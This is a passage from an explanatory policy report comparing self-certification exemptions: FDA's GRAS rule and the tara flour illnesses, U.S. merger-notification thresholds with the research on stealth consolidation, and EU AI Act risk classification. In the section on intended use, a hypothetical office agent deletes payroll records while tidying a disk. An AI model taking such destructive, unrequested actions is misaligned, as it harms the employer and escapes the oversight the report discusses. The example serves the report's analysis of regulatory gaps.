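FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) puts the final official count, as of 21 October 2022, at 393 reported illnesses in 39 states, with 133 hospital stays and no deaths. This is about one report for every 71 pouches. FDA calls the figures estimates because they come from complaints rather than confirmed diagnoses. Other counts are higher. Within two weeks of the recall, Daily Harvest said it had nearly 500 reports, according to Medical Xpress (2022). William Marler, whose law firm represented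 339 of the victims, puts the total at about 470 in Marler Blog's *FDA’s New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026). He says nearly 40 of the firm's clients in the tara cases lost a gallbladder.

FDA inspected and took samples, while Daily Harvest investigated the cause itself and identified tara flour as a possible contributor. The flour had come from a mill in Peru through an importer in Colorado to a manufacturer in Minnesota. FDA asked for records showing that the company had concluded the flour was GRAS, but received none, and nobody had sent the agency a notice. This appears to be a more basic failure than a biased panel, because the flour reached customers with no sign that anyone had done the safety assessment that the exemption requires.

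In September 2023, Canadian authorities told businesses to stop buying and selling tara flour. FDA did not announce until May 2024 that the flour was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The flour had too little safety data and no history of common use before 1958, so it was an unapproved additive and any food containing it was unlawful. Daily Intake's *FDA Concludes that Tara Flour Is Not GRAS* (2024) notes that tara gum, a thickener from another part of the same seed, has a well-established safety record. A buyer could easily have assumed that the flour was closely related to a familiar ingredient.

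Tara flour is the leading suspect but not the proven cause. FDA (2024) stated that it had "found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak". Apart from the company's own inquiry, the best evidence that the flour caused the illnesses is that a second product containing it, a mango and pineapple smoothie from Revive Superfoods, also appears to have made people ill. Marler's firm represented 33 of those customers. Coincidence is less likely when two quite different foods share an unusual ingredient, although this evidence comes from a lawyer with an interest in the answer. FDA's legal finding doesn't depend on the cause, because an ingredient without adequate safety data fails the GRAS test even if it later turns out to be harmless.

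### The industry's case

Food companies argue that the exemption lets them bring useful ingredients to market without a long wait. In Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026), Jeff Ventura of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade association, describes GRAS as a route for innovative ingredients. His association would accept a public registry but wants companies to keep the right to decide for themselves whether their ingredients are safe.

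FDA's limited capacity supports the argument about delay. The agency expects that it would sometimes need 360 days instead of 180 to answer compulsory notices. It also concedes that full notices for every ingredient already in use would probably overburden its staff. If companies had to wait for an answer before selling, some harmless ingredients would be delayed by about a year.

The direct cost of a notice looks modest. FDA estimates that its proposal would cost industry $10.5 million a year and bring in 210 notices a year, including 16 for animal food. That is $50,000 per notice, or somewhat less, since the $10.5 million also covers short filings for older ingredients.

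Whether full review would be worth that much depends heavily on how many people eat the ingredient. Suppose, for illustration, that an illness leading to a hospital stay does $50,000 of harm and any other illness $2,000. The reported Daily Harvest illnesses then did about $7.2 million of harm. If a $50,000 review caught half of such ingredients, it would pay for itself only if more than about one new ingredient in 70 were that dangerous, and counting losses from delay would raise that threshold. For an ingredient that reached 100 times as many people, the threshold would fall to about one in 7,000. The case for full review is therefore fairly weak for a minor ingredient in a niche product, but strong for one that will soon be in every supermarket.

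The industry can also point out that companies have cleared at least 1,000 ingredients without telling FDA, and very few are known to have caused anything like the illnesses of 2022. Makers of harmful ingredients also risk lawsuits, seizures and injunctions. The record is good evidence that most self-cleared ingredients do not make people ill within days, but much weaker evidence about slow harm. The Daily Harvest customers noticed the link because they fell ill soon after eating an unusual meal. If an ingredient in hundreds of products slightly raised the risk of liver disease over 20 years, no customer could trace the illness to it, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the maker.

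### The federal proposal

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), directed FDA to explore a rule that would end self-determination. The rule that FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 would instead require companies to notify FDA of their GRAS conclusions, in notices that the public could look up. Companies would still make the decision and could start selling before they filed.

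For ingredients already on the market, a company would have one year to send a short description of the substance and its uses, with proof that it was on sale before the rule took effect. The company would not have to include any safety data. FDA would publish these filings with a warning that it had not necessarily reviewed them. The proposal would also extend an existing exemption for packaging chemicals that people consume in tiny amounts, so that it could cover substances added directly to food.

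A company that didn't file a notice could keep selling the ingredient, and FDA would only treat the missing notice as a reason to examine it sooner. This gives companies with weak evidence a reason not to file, because a notice would put that evidence in front of FDA, while not filing matters only if the agency finds out about the ingredient. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, calls the proposal an important step but objects to the lack of clear enforcement and of safety data on older ingredients (CSPI, 2026).

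Marler also supports the proposal but thinks it would not have kept the lentil crumbles off the market. The timing supports his view. If Daily Harvest had filed a notice on the first day of sales, FDA's 180 days would have run until late October, four months after the recall. The rule might still have helped, because a company that has to write down its case for an ingredient's safety may discover that it doesn't have one. But federal law already required importers to verify their foreign suppliers, and that had not kept the flour out.

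As of early December 2026, the rule is still a proposal, open for comment until December 9. National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and companies would then have 18 months to comply with the duty to notify. Even if FDA published the final rule in June 2027, the duty would not start until about February 2029.

A lawsuit could delay it further. FDA now relies on its general power to make rules for enforcing the food law efficiently, which the court mentioned in 2021 as a possible basis for mandatory notices. The agency must still justify reversing its 2016 position. Latham & Watkins thinks abolishing self-determination altogether would probably take an act of Congress, and HHS has encouraged Congress to legislate further. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027.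 The Center for Science in the Public Interest wants them to require FDA review before any new food chemical goes on sale, though the President could veto such a bill.

### New York's disclosure bill

No state requires companies to disclose their GRAS decisions, but New York came close in 2026. The Assembly voted 106 to 32 for a bill that would have banned the sale of food containing a self-cleared ingredient until a detailed report on it was in a public state database. Failing to report would therefore have had a much more serious consequence than under FDA's proposal. The bill exempted ingredients that FDA had already reviewed and independent businesses with 100 or fewer employees.

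Industry groups feared that the reports would reveal trade secrets, according to Food Processing's *NY Governor Vetoes a Bill Requiring GRAS Details*. Because most food manufacturers sell across the country, one state's rule might also have changed their practices nationwide.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State's Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026) lists her reasons. She considered food ingredients a federal matter, pointed to FDA's proposal, and objected that the state had not budgeted for the cost. She also objected to the bill's ban on three additives, which was separate from its GRAS disclosure rules. One of the three was potassium bromate, which many of New York's pizza and bagel makers use in their flour. In WAMC's *Hochul plans to veto bill that would have banned three food additives* (2026), a lawyer at the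 Center for Science in the Public Interest said he expected lawmakers to bring the bill back in January.

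## Mergers too small to report

Companies planning to merge in the United States must notify the government in advance only if the deal is large. The competition authorities usually hear nothing about smaller mergers, much as the FDA hears nothing about many food ingredients. Unlike those ingredients, small mergers can be found in business databases and ownership records, so economists can compare deals above and below the reporting threshold. This gives them unusually good evidence of the exemption's effects.

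### Who has to report

Since 1914 the Clayton Act has prohibited mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The ban was hard to enforce because officials often learned of a merger too late. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) describes how rivals merged quietly and combined their assets before anybody could object. Undoing such a deal was slow. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

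The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and to wait 30 days before completing it. If the deal raises concerns, one of the agencies can ask for more information, which extends the wait. It may then negotiate changes, such as the sale of some branches, or sue to block the merger.

The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year in line with gross national product. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, a law firm's client note, gives the figures in force since 17 February 2026:

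| Value of the deal | Do the parties have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| $133.9 million to $535.5 million | Only if one party has assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and another has at least $26.8 million |
| Over $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties |

A few other exemptions apply to particular kinds of deal. The middle row matters most for young technology companies, because a start-up with valuable patents but little revenue and few assets on its books can sell for half a billion dollars without a filing.

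The exemption removes only the duty to notify and wait. An exempt merger still has to satisfy the Clayton Act, and the agencies can investigate and sue even after the companies combine. The law firm HSF Kramer says the agencies often challenge such deals, but research suggests they miss nearly all the harmful ones.

### Small deals in small markets

Congress exempted small mergers because it assumed that only very large ones could do much harm to competition. The assumption is reasonable for companies that sell nationwide, since a small company usually has a small share of a national market. But in a local market, a small company may be the customer's only alternative.

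Dialysis clinics, for example, filter the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week, so patients choose a clinic close to home. Suppose a town has three clinics, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the patients, and the largest buys the second largest for $4 million. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. The purchase raises it from 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800 to 80² + 20² = 6,800, an increase of 3,000 points. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) notes that even 2,000 points is more than ten times the increase that the agencies' 2010 guidelines presumed likely to strengthen market power.

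The price is 3% of the reporting threshold. A chain could buy 33 such clinics, each in a different town, in a single $132 million deal without reporting it. But a railway and a shoe manufacturer would have to report a $10 billion merger, even though it would leave every customer with as many choices as before.

### When the threshold rose

In 2001 the reporting threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to study the effects of notification. He compared deals between the old and new thresholds, which had just become exempt, with larger deals, which companies still had to report. Changes caused by a recession or a new president's policies should have shown up in both groups. He also separated mergers within one industry from other mergers, because those within an industry are more likely to remove a competitor. The sample covered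 more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while investigations of larger deals continued to rise and fall with the number of mergers. Newly exempt mergers between companies in the same industry rose sharply, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of this rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the threshold change led to the consolidation of more than $50 billion of American output over the next ten years.

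The rise in mergers suggests that review had been deterring them. The break-even rule in the first section leaves out this benefit because it counts only the harmful cases that a reviewer catches. Suppose that 40 pairs of competitors want to make a harmful merger, and that the agencies stop nine out of ten harmful mergers they hear about. Preparing a merger is expensive, so perhaps only five pairs try. The agencies then stop four or five mergers, but review has prevented 39 or 40, and the agencies have spent nothing examining the 35 that nobody proposed.

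Deterrence is another reason not to exempt a category just because it has a clean record, since the prospect of review may have kept harmful cases away.

### Does more consolidation mean more harm?

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but not that those mergers were harmful. He makes three objections.

Stapp argues, first, that the industry codes Wollmann used to identify competitors are far too broad. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart would count as competitors. He cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments, which found that in 52 of them the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. This is a weakness, but broad codes would normally blur the contrast between the two kinds of merger rather than create one.

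His second objection is that companies may merge with competitors for good reasons. Before 2001, a small merger that would have saved money might not have been worth the cost of filing, or the companies might have feared that the agencies would challenge it by mistake. Wollmann himself wrote that his results did not show which threshold was better, because he had measured neither the harm from consolidation nor the savings from the exemption.

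Finally, Stapp points out that the agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, which is too few to show an effect on enforcement. But the number of blocked mergers is a poor measure of enforcement. Wollmann (2018) explains in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* that companies usually restructure a challenged merger instead of abandoning it, and that the count leaves out mergers that companies never propose.

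### Dialysis clinics

The final version of Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, largely answers Stapp's first two objections for one industry. It uses local markets instead of industry codes and measures what happened to patients. Wollmann followed about 4,000 ownership changes at individual dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them.

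When a reported purchase would have left a town with one or two clinic owners, the FTC usually required the companies to sell the clinic to somebody else. It did so for nearly 90% of the purchases that raised concentration most. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that, all else equal, exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely.

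Medicare, the federal health insurance program, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete for patients through quality. A clinic that improves its care may attract patients from the clinic across town, but an owner of both gains nothing when a patient switches between them. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, the annual survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose 4 points from 64%. Neither rate had been getting worse before the purchases, and Wollmann found no such declines in quality after reported ones.

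He then modeled how patients choose clinics and how clinics choose quality to estimate the effect of making every dialysis merger in the period reportable. Patients would have lived longer, a benefit worth about $2.1 billion. The government would have spent only about $10 million more, largely because companies would not have proposed most of the harmful mergers.

The government's estimated cost of $10 million leaves out what companies would have spent on complying, but this probably doesn't change the result. About 2,000 of the clinic purchases were exempt, so compliance would have had to cost more than $1 million per clinic to cancel out the benefits. The lowest filing fee is now $35,000, according to Lowenstein's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. At that price, 2,000 separate filings would have cost $70 million, which is seven times the government's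 estimated cost but only about 3% of the benefits. Lawyers' fees would have added to this.

Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido (2026) offer a different account in *The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health*. In preliminary results from 856 mergers, they found that patients' annual death rate rose by 0.7 percentage points in the year of a merger. They blame clinic closures, which displaced patients and made them miss treatments. But hospital stays fell over the next five years, as weaker clinics closed and the remaining ones improved. In their central estimate, the early deaths cost $3.5 billion and the later improvement saved about $700 million. Their lowest estimate of the deaths' cost is $428 million, which would make the mergers beneficial on balance.

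They also found that changes in concentration did not predict the effects on health. If so, an agency that relied on market shares would often challenge the wrong mergers. But their sample includes mergers in which the FTC had already made companies sell clinics in the most concentrated places, which could hide some of the harm. Advance notice would be useful either way, because an agency could require a plan for moving patients before any clinic closed.

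Anesthesia practices provide a second test. In 2023 the FTC sued over a "roll-up", in which one buyer acquires many small competitors one after another. *Painful Bargaining* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2024), which Wollmann co-wrote, identified 18 similar roll-ups and found that prices rose sharply as buyers acquired competing practices. Stapp's objection therefore looks weak for local health care. But economists had good reason to expect harm in these industries, so the findings don't show that small mergers are usually harmful.

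### Deals priced just below the threshold

Companies can also adjust a deal to fit the exemption. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. Estimates in the full article range from 28% to 45%, and it found no similar cluster further from the threshold. The paper also reports that these deals tend to involve private companies and contract terms that make it easier to agree on a low price, such as payments that depend on later results or jobs for the target's managers.

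For example, a buyer willing to pay $140 million for a private company could instead pay $130 million for the shares and promise the founders another $10 million through employment contracts. The official price would then be $3.9 million below the current threshold, and the founders would be no worse off. After such deals, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyers and their competitors, which suggests that some of the deals reduced competition. Reviewing all of them would have increased in-depth requests for information by only 4% to 6%.

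Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, found no such cluster among purchases of publicly traded companies, but they did find signs of harm. After mergers just below the threshold, the combined companies spent less on research and equipment and obtained fewer patents than after mergers just above it. Their competitors' shares also did better. If the exempt mergers had simply made the companies more efficient, investors should have expected competitors to lose business.

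These findings are compatible with those on private companies, because a deal can escape review without anyone manipulating its price. A private company has no market price, so the parties have some freedom in setting one. A listed company has a public share price and shareholders who vote on the offer, so its managers have little room to accept less in return for jobs. Purchases of listed companies therefore fall above or below the threshold largely by chance, but those below it still escape notification. Comparing deals on either side is also more convincing without manipulation, since they should otherwise be much alike.

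But it raises a difficulty for the deterrence argument. If the prospect of review discouraged purchases of listed companies, there should be fewer deals just above the threshold than just below it. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that filing instead makes companies behave better afterwards, because they expect the agencies to keep watching them. As evidence, Aggarwal and Baxamusa find that exempt mergers reduced investment more when the buyer had not yet made a reportable merger. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

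Other companies keep exempt deals quiet. Securities law requires a listed company to announce an acquisition promptly if it is worth at least 10% of the buyer's assets. Barrios and Wollmann found that the share of mergers between companies in the same industry dropped by 11% at that threshold, but only among deals exempt from merger notification. Managers apparently avoided buying competitors when an announcement might alert the agencies. Barrios and Wollmann also estimate that listed companies made $2.3 trillion of acquisitions between 2002 and 2016 without disclosing the individual deals.

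### Nvidia, Groq and deals that are not mergers

A company can sometimes get much of what a merger would give it without buying anything that counts towards the threshold. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip designer. Groq's founder, president and main engineers went to work for Nvidia. HSF Kramer explains that the companies apparently made no filing, although the price was about 150 times the reporting threshold. The license was nonexclusive, so Groq could license the same technology to others, and the FTC does not treat such a license as an asset. Hiring people does not require a filing either.

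Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March 2026, suggesting that the companies might have chosen this structure to avoid review. Under an FTC rule, the agencies must disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the deal. They have used the rule only occasionally. In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for options on a medical subsidiary, while a specially created company held the voting shares until regulators cleared the deal. The agencies called this an avoidance scheme, and each company paid a $2.5 million penalty. Together the penalties came to less than 0.1% of the price, which is unlikely to deter companies that want to close a deal quickly.

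HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not apply to the Groq deal because Groq still exists, runs its own business and can license its technology to Nvidia's competitors. The senators reply that the license is worth much less to a competitor now that the people who developed the technology work for Nvidia. Under the test that FTC staff proposed after the Canon case, the answer depends on whether the companies chose the deal's structure to benefit from avoiding or delaying a filing, and their motives are hard to establish from outside.

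The firm also says that companies may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold, even if their purpose is to avoid a filing. If so, many of the deals that Kepler and colleagues found broke no rule. A side payment that is really part of the price is harder to defend, because counting it puts the price above the threshold.

### The rules in 2026

The FTC has focused on getting more information about deals that companies already report. In 2024 it adopted a longer notification form, citing Wollmann's research among other work. A federal court in Texas struck down the form about a year after it took effect. The FTC appealed, and in March 2026 it said it might write another rule whatever the outcome. The longer form would not have made small dialysis mergers reportable, because Congress sets the size thresholds.

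Several states, including California, Oregon, New York and Illinois, have their own programs for reviewing health care mergers. Washington, California and Colorado have adopted reporting requirements that cover all industries. Australia switched from voluntary to compulsory merger notification in 2026.

A much lower federal threshold for every industry would bring in many harmless deals. According to Aggarwal and Baxamusa, the agencies investigated only 169 of the 1,637 mergers that companies reported in 2020, about one in ten. The exemption's effects also seem to vary by industry. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the 2001 change with a shift towards mergers within industries and towards repeat buyers, but finds that goods-producing and service industries responded very differently.

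Wollmann has suggested that each industry could have its own reporting threshold, according to Chicago Booth, where he used to teach. Dialysis companies might then have to report a $4 million purchase, while manufacturers that sell nationwide would keep the present threshold. He also favors a short disclosure form for small deals, so that the agencies would learn of mergers in advance without buyers having to prepare a full filing.

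## Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use, whereas merger law sorts deals mainly by their value. Lawmakers drew up the classes, but the company that develops a system (its "provider") usually decides its class. The strictest duties have not started yet. An amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

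### Four classes, and a separate track for models

| Class | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way | February 2025; December 2026 for new bans on sexual images |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; safety components of regulated products | Extensive checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | December 2027 or August 2028 |
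| Transparency duties | Chatbots; image generators | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older generators |
| The rest | Spam filters | Almost none, though the Act encourages voluntary codes | – |

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) counts these four classes, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. The transparency duties are hard to place in a ranking because they can also apply to a high-risk system. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet both sets of duties.

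The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as documenting the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents.

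The main proxy for systemic risk is the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 presumes that a model is in the top tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments, the estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion fragments, the estimate would be just over the threshold, though the model would probably not be noticeably more dangerous.

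Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't reflect better training methods or the extra computation that many models now use when answering. The Commission can therefore put a model in the top tier even if it is below the threshold, or change the threshold.

### What a high-risk label requires

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must use suitable data and check them for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so people can oversee it. The provider then assesses whether the system meets the rules, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database.

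An outside body does the checking less often than the label suggests. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows three arrangements:

- **Biometric systems:** the provider may check its own work if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by a government.
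- **The other seven areas on the list of sensitive uses:** the provider does the assessment itself.
- **AI in regulated products:** the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body.

Thus nobody outside the company has to examine a recruitment tool before it goes on sale, even though it is in the highest risk class the law allows on the market. The Commission can extend outside checks to the seven other areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available.

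In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Suppose a biased recruitment tool does €1 million of damage to the applicants it wrongly rejects, and the provider's own assessment catches 30% of biased tools. At the upper estimate of €14,500, the assessment prevents more damage than it costs if more than about one tool in 20 is biased. But a study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Act also requires, at €193,000 or more. If a small company set one up for a single tool, more than two-thirds of such tools would need to be biased for the damage prevented to exceed both costs. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies simplify their quality systems, which makes sense on these figures.

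Older systems are largely exempt from the new duties. If a provider first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. American law made a similar concession for medical devices already on sale in 1976. The EU exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major improvements.

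### Article 6, step by step

A provider can classify its system by answering four questions:

1. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and does the law require an outside assessment of that product? If so, it is high-risk.
2. If not, does its intended use appear in Annex III, the list of sensitive uses? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk.
3. If the use is on the list, does the system profile people? If so, it is always high-risk.
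4. If it doesn't profile anyone, does it meet one of the conditions for the exception in Article 6(3)? If so, it is exempt. If not, it is high-risk.

The product route includes AI-enabled medical devices that need an outside assessment under European law. The Omnibus narrowed the route by excluding AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider intended it for. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software for a household gas appliance that the provider describes as saving fuel, but that could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning if it failed. The article predates the final Omnibus, but the new wording appears to lead to the same result.

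The Omnibus also put machinery under separate rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so makers of industrial robots will mostly follow those rules instead of the AI Act's.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes, which form a single area. It covers only specified uses within each area. Under employment, for instance, it includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not every program a personnel department might use.

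Article 6(3) exempts a listed use if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
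- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

The rule on profiling overrides all four conditions. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN predicts that most providers who make mistakes will make them in applying Article 6(3). His company sells help with such questions, but the conditions do leave a lot open to interpretation.

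### One recruitment tool in two versions

Suppose a company sells software to an employer that receives 2,000 applications. Version A copies each applicant's qualifications and employment dates into a standard form and flags duplicates. Recruiters read every form. Version B also predicts how well each applicant would perform and lists the highest scorers first.

| Question | Version A | Version B |
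|---|---|---|
| Regulated product? | No | No |
| Use listed in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Profiling? | Probably not, because it records facts without evaluating people | Yes, because it predicts their performance at work |
| Condition for the exception? | Yes, a narrow procedural task | Irrelevant |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

The override applies to version B even if its provider argues that the score only prepares for a recruiter's decision, because EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. This is sensible, since a recruiter with 2,000 applications may never reach the bottom of the list.

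Version A can also harm applicants. If it fails to read unusual layouts and leaves the qualifications blank on 3% of the forms, 60 applicants are at a disadvantage even though nobody scored them. A version that estimated "years of relevant experience" from job titles would be harder to classify, because it would do more than copy facts. Its provider would have an incentive to call the estimate simple data extraction.

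### Claiming the exception and losing it

A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale and give it to the authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in the EU database. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would have abolished this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

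In the shortened entry, the provider still has to describe the system's intended purpose and state which condition it relies on, but it no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A few sentences of reasons would have taken little work, since the provider must document its assessment anyway. Without them, researchers and journalists will find it harder to spot doubtful claims.

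Article 80, which the Omnibus left unchanged, lets a national market surveillance authority overturn a provider's claim that its system is exempt. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification. If it disagrees with the provider, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses that deadline or if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies pay at most the lower amount. For many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes the authority's place.

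This is stronger than the American exemption for food ingredients, because the authorities have a list of exempt systems and can demand the evidence. But the provider can start selling as soon as it has registered, without anyone reviewing the claim. A larger gap is that providers who think their systems fall outside Annex III altogether have nothing to document or register under Article 6(3). If the seller of version A described it as a general document converter, it might not appear in the database, even if most of its customers were recruiters.

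### How many systems are high-risk

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organization, classified 106 AI systems used in various business functions under the draft Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of this sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to be high-risk. The sample was not random and the rules have changed since, so these percentages are a poor guide to the market today, but the large unclear group shows that even specialists often could not apply the draft rules with confidence.

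The people who will apply the rules are often not specialists. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classify systems, notes that theoretical analyses had found the rules complex, but no earlier study had examined how they work in practice, particularly for people without legal expertise. There is no evidence yet on how often providers will misuse the exception, because it does not apply until December 2027. An authority could find out by requesting the assessments for a random sample of entries in the register.

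### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and released the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a senior official had warned in January that the Commission needed more time to provide legal certainty. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

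The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will probably start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from an example will need to document good reasons. If the final version appears on time, companies will have about 11 months to use it before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Is intended use the right proxy?

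Supporters of classifying AI systems by intended use say the approach is predictable. A company that plans to build a CV-ranking tool can read the list and budget for the high-risk duties before it writes any code. Supporters also consider the approach proportionate. The same language model can rank job applicants or correct spelling, and classifying the model by its worst possible use would burden every spelling checker built on it.

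Critics object that classifying systems by intended use misses general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and file storage, because their risk depends on the action they take. Suppose an employer buys an agent sold as an office assistant and uses it to format meeting minutes. The next week, an employee asks it to turn down the weakest job applicants, and it ranks them and sends the rejections. A day later, it deletes the payroll records while tidying a disk. The product and its intended use are the same in all three cases.

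Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organization can itself become a provider under the Act by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or by building an agent to sift job applicants' CVs. The original seller cannot simply disclaim such uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reads the draft guidelines as requiring a company to assess a multi-purpose system for each use, and a narrow description as not enough if people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose.

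Critics can reply that an employer who types one instruction is unlikely to know that it has become a provider, and could hardly write technical documentation for someone else's model. The seller must normally help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A strict reading of the test of realistic use would make nearly all capable agents high-risk, because some customer will realistically ask almost any of them to screen applicants. This would remove the proportionality that supporters value.

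The deleted payroll records are harder to fit into the Act, because routine file management is not a listed use. Supporters can point out that the employer may still have a claim under contract law, and that the Commission can update Annex III. In doing so, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether its effects are reversible, the features critics care about. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and each addition would cover a whole use rather than a single deletion. The Omnibus lists agentic AI among the codes for outside assessors but does not add it to Annex III.

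Lawmakers have already gone beyond intended use in one of the new prohibitions. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by calling its product a photo editor. A similar test for agents could depend on whether irreversible actions are foreseeable and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. It would be less predictable than a list, because companies would have to judge which safeguards are adequate.

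Intended use is a good proxy for risk when a product has one job, such as ranking CVs, but a poor one for an agent that can do thousands of different things. Reclassifying the whole agent would either burden its harmless uses or leave its dangerous ones unchecked. Such agents also need a check when they are about to act, like the approval prompts in AI coding agents. The Act's duty of human oversight could require this check, but only for systems that are already high-risk.

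## Which actions of AI coding agents wait for approval

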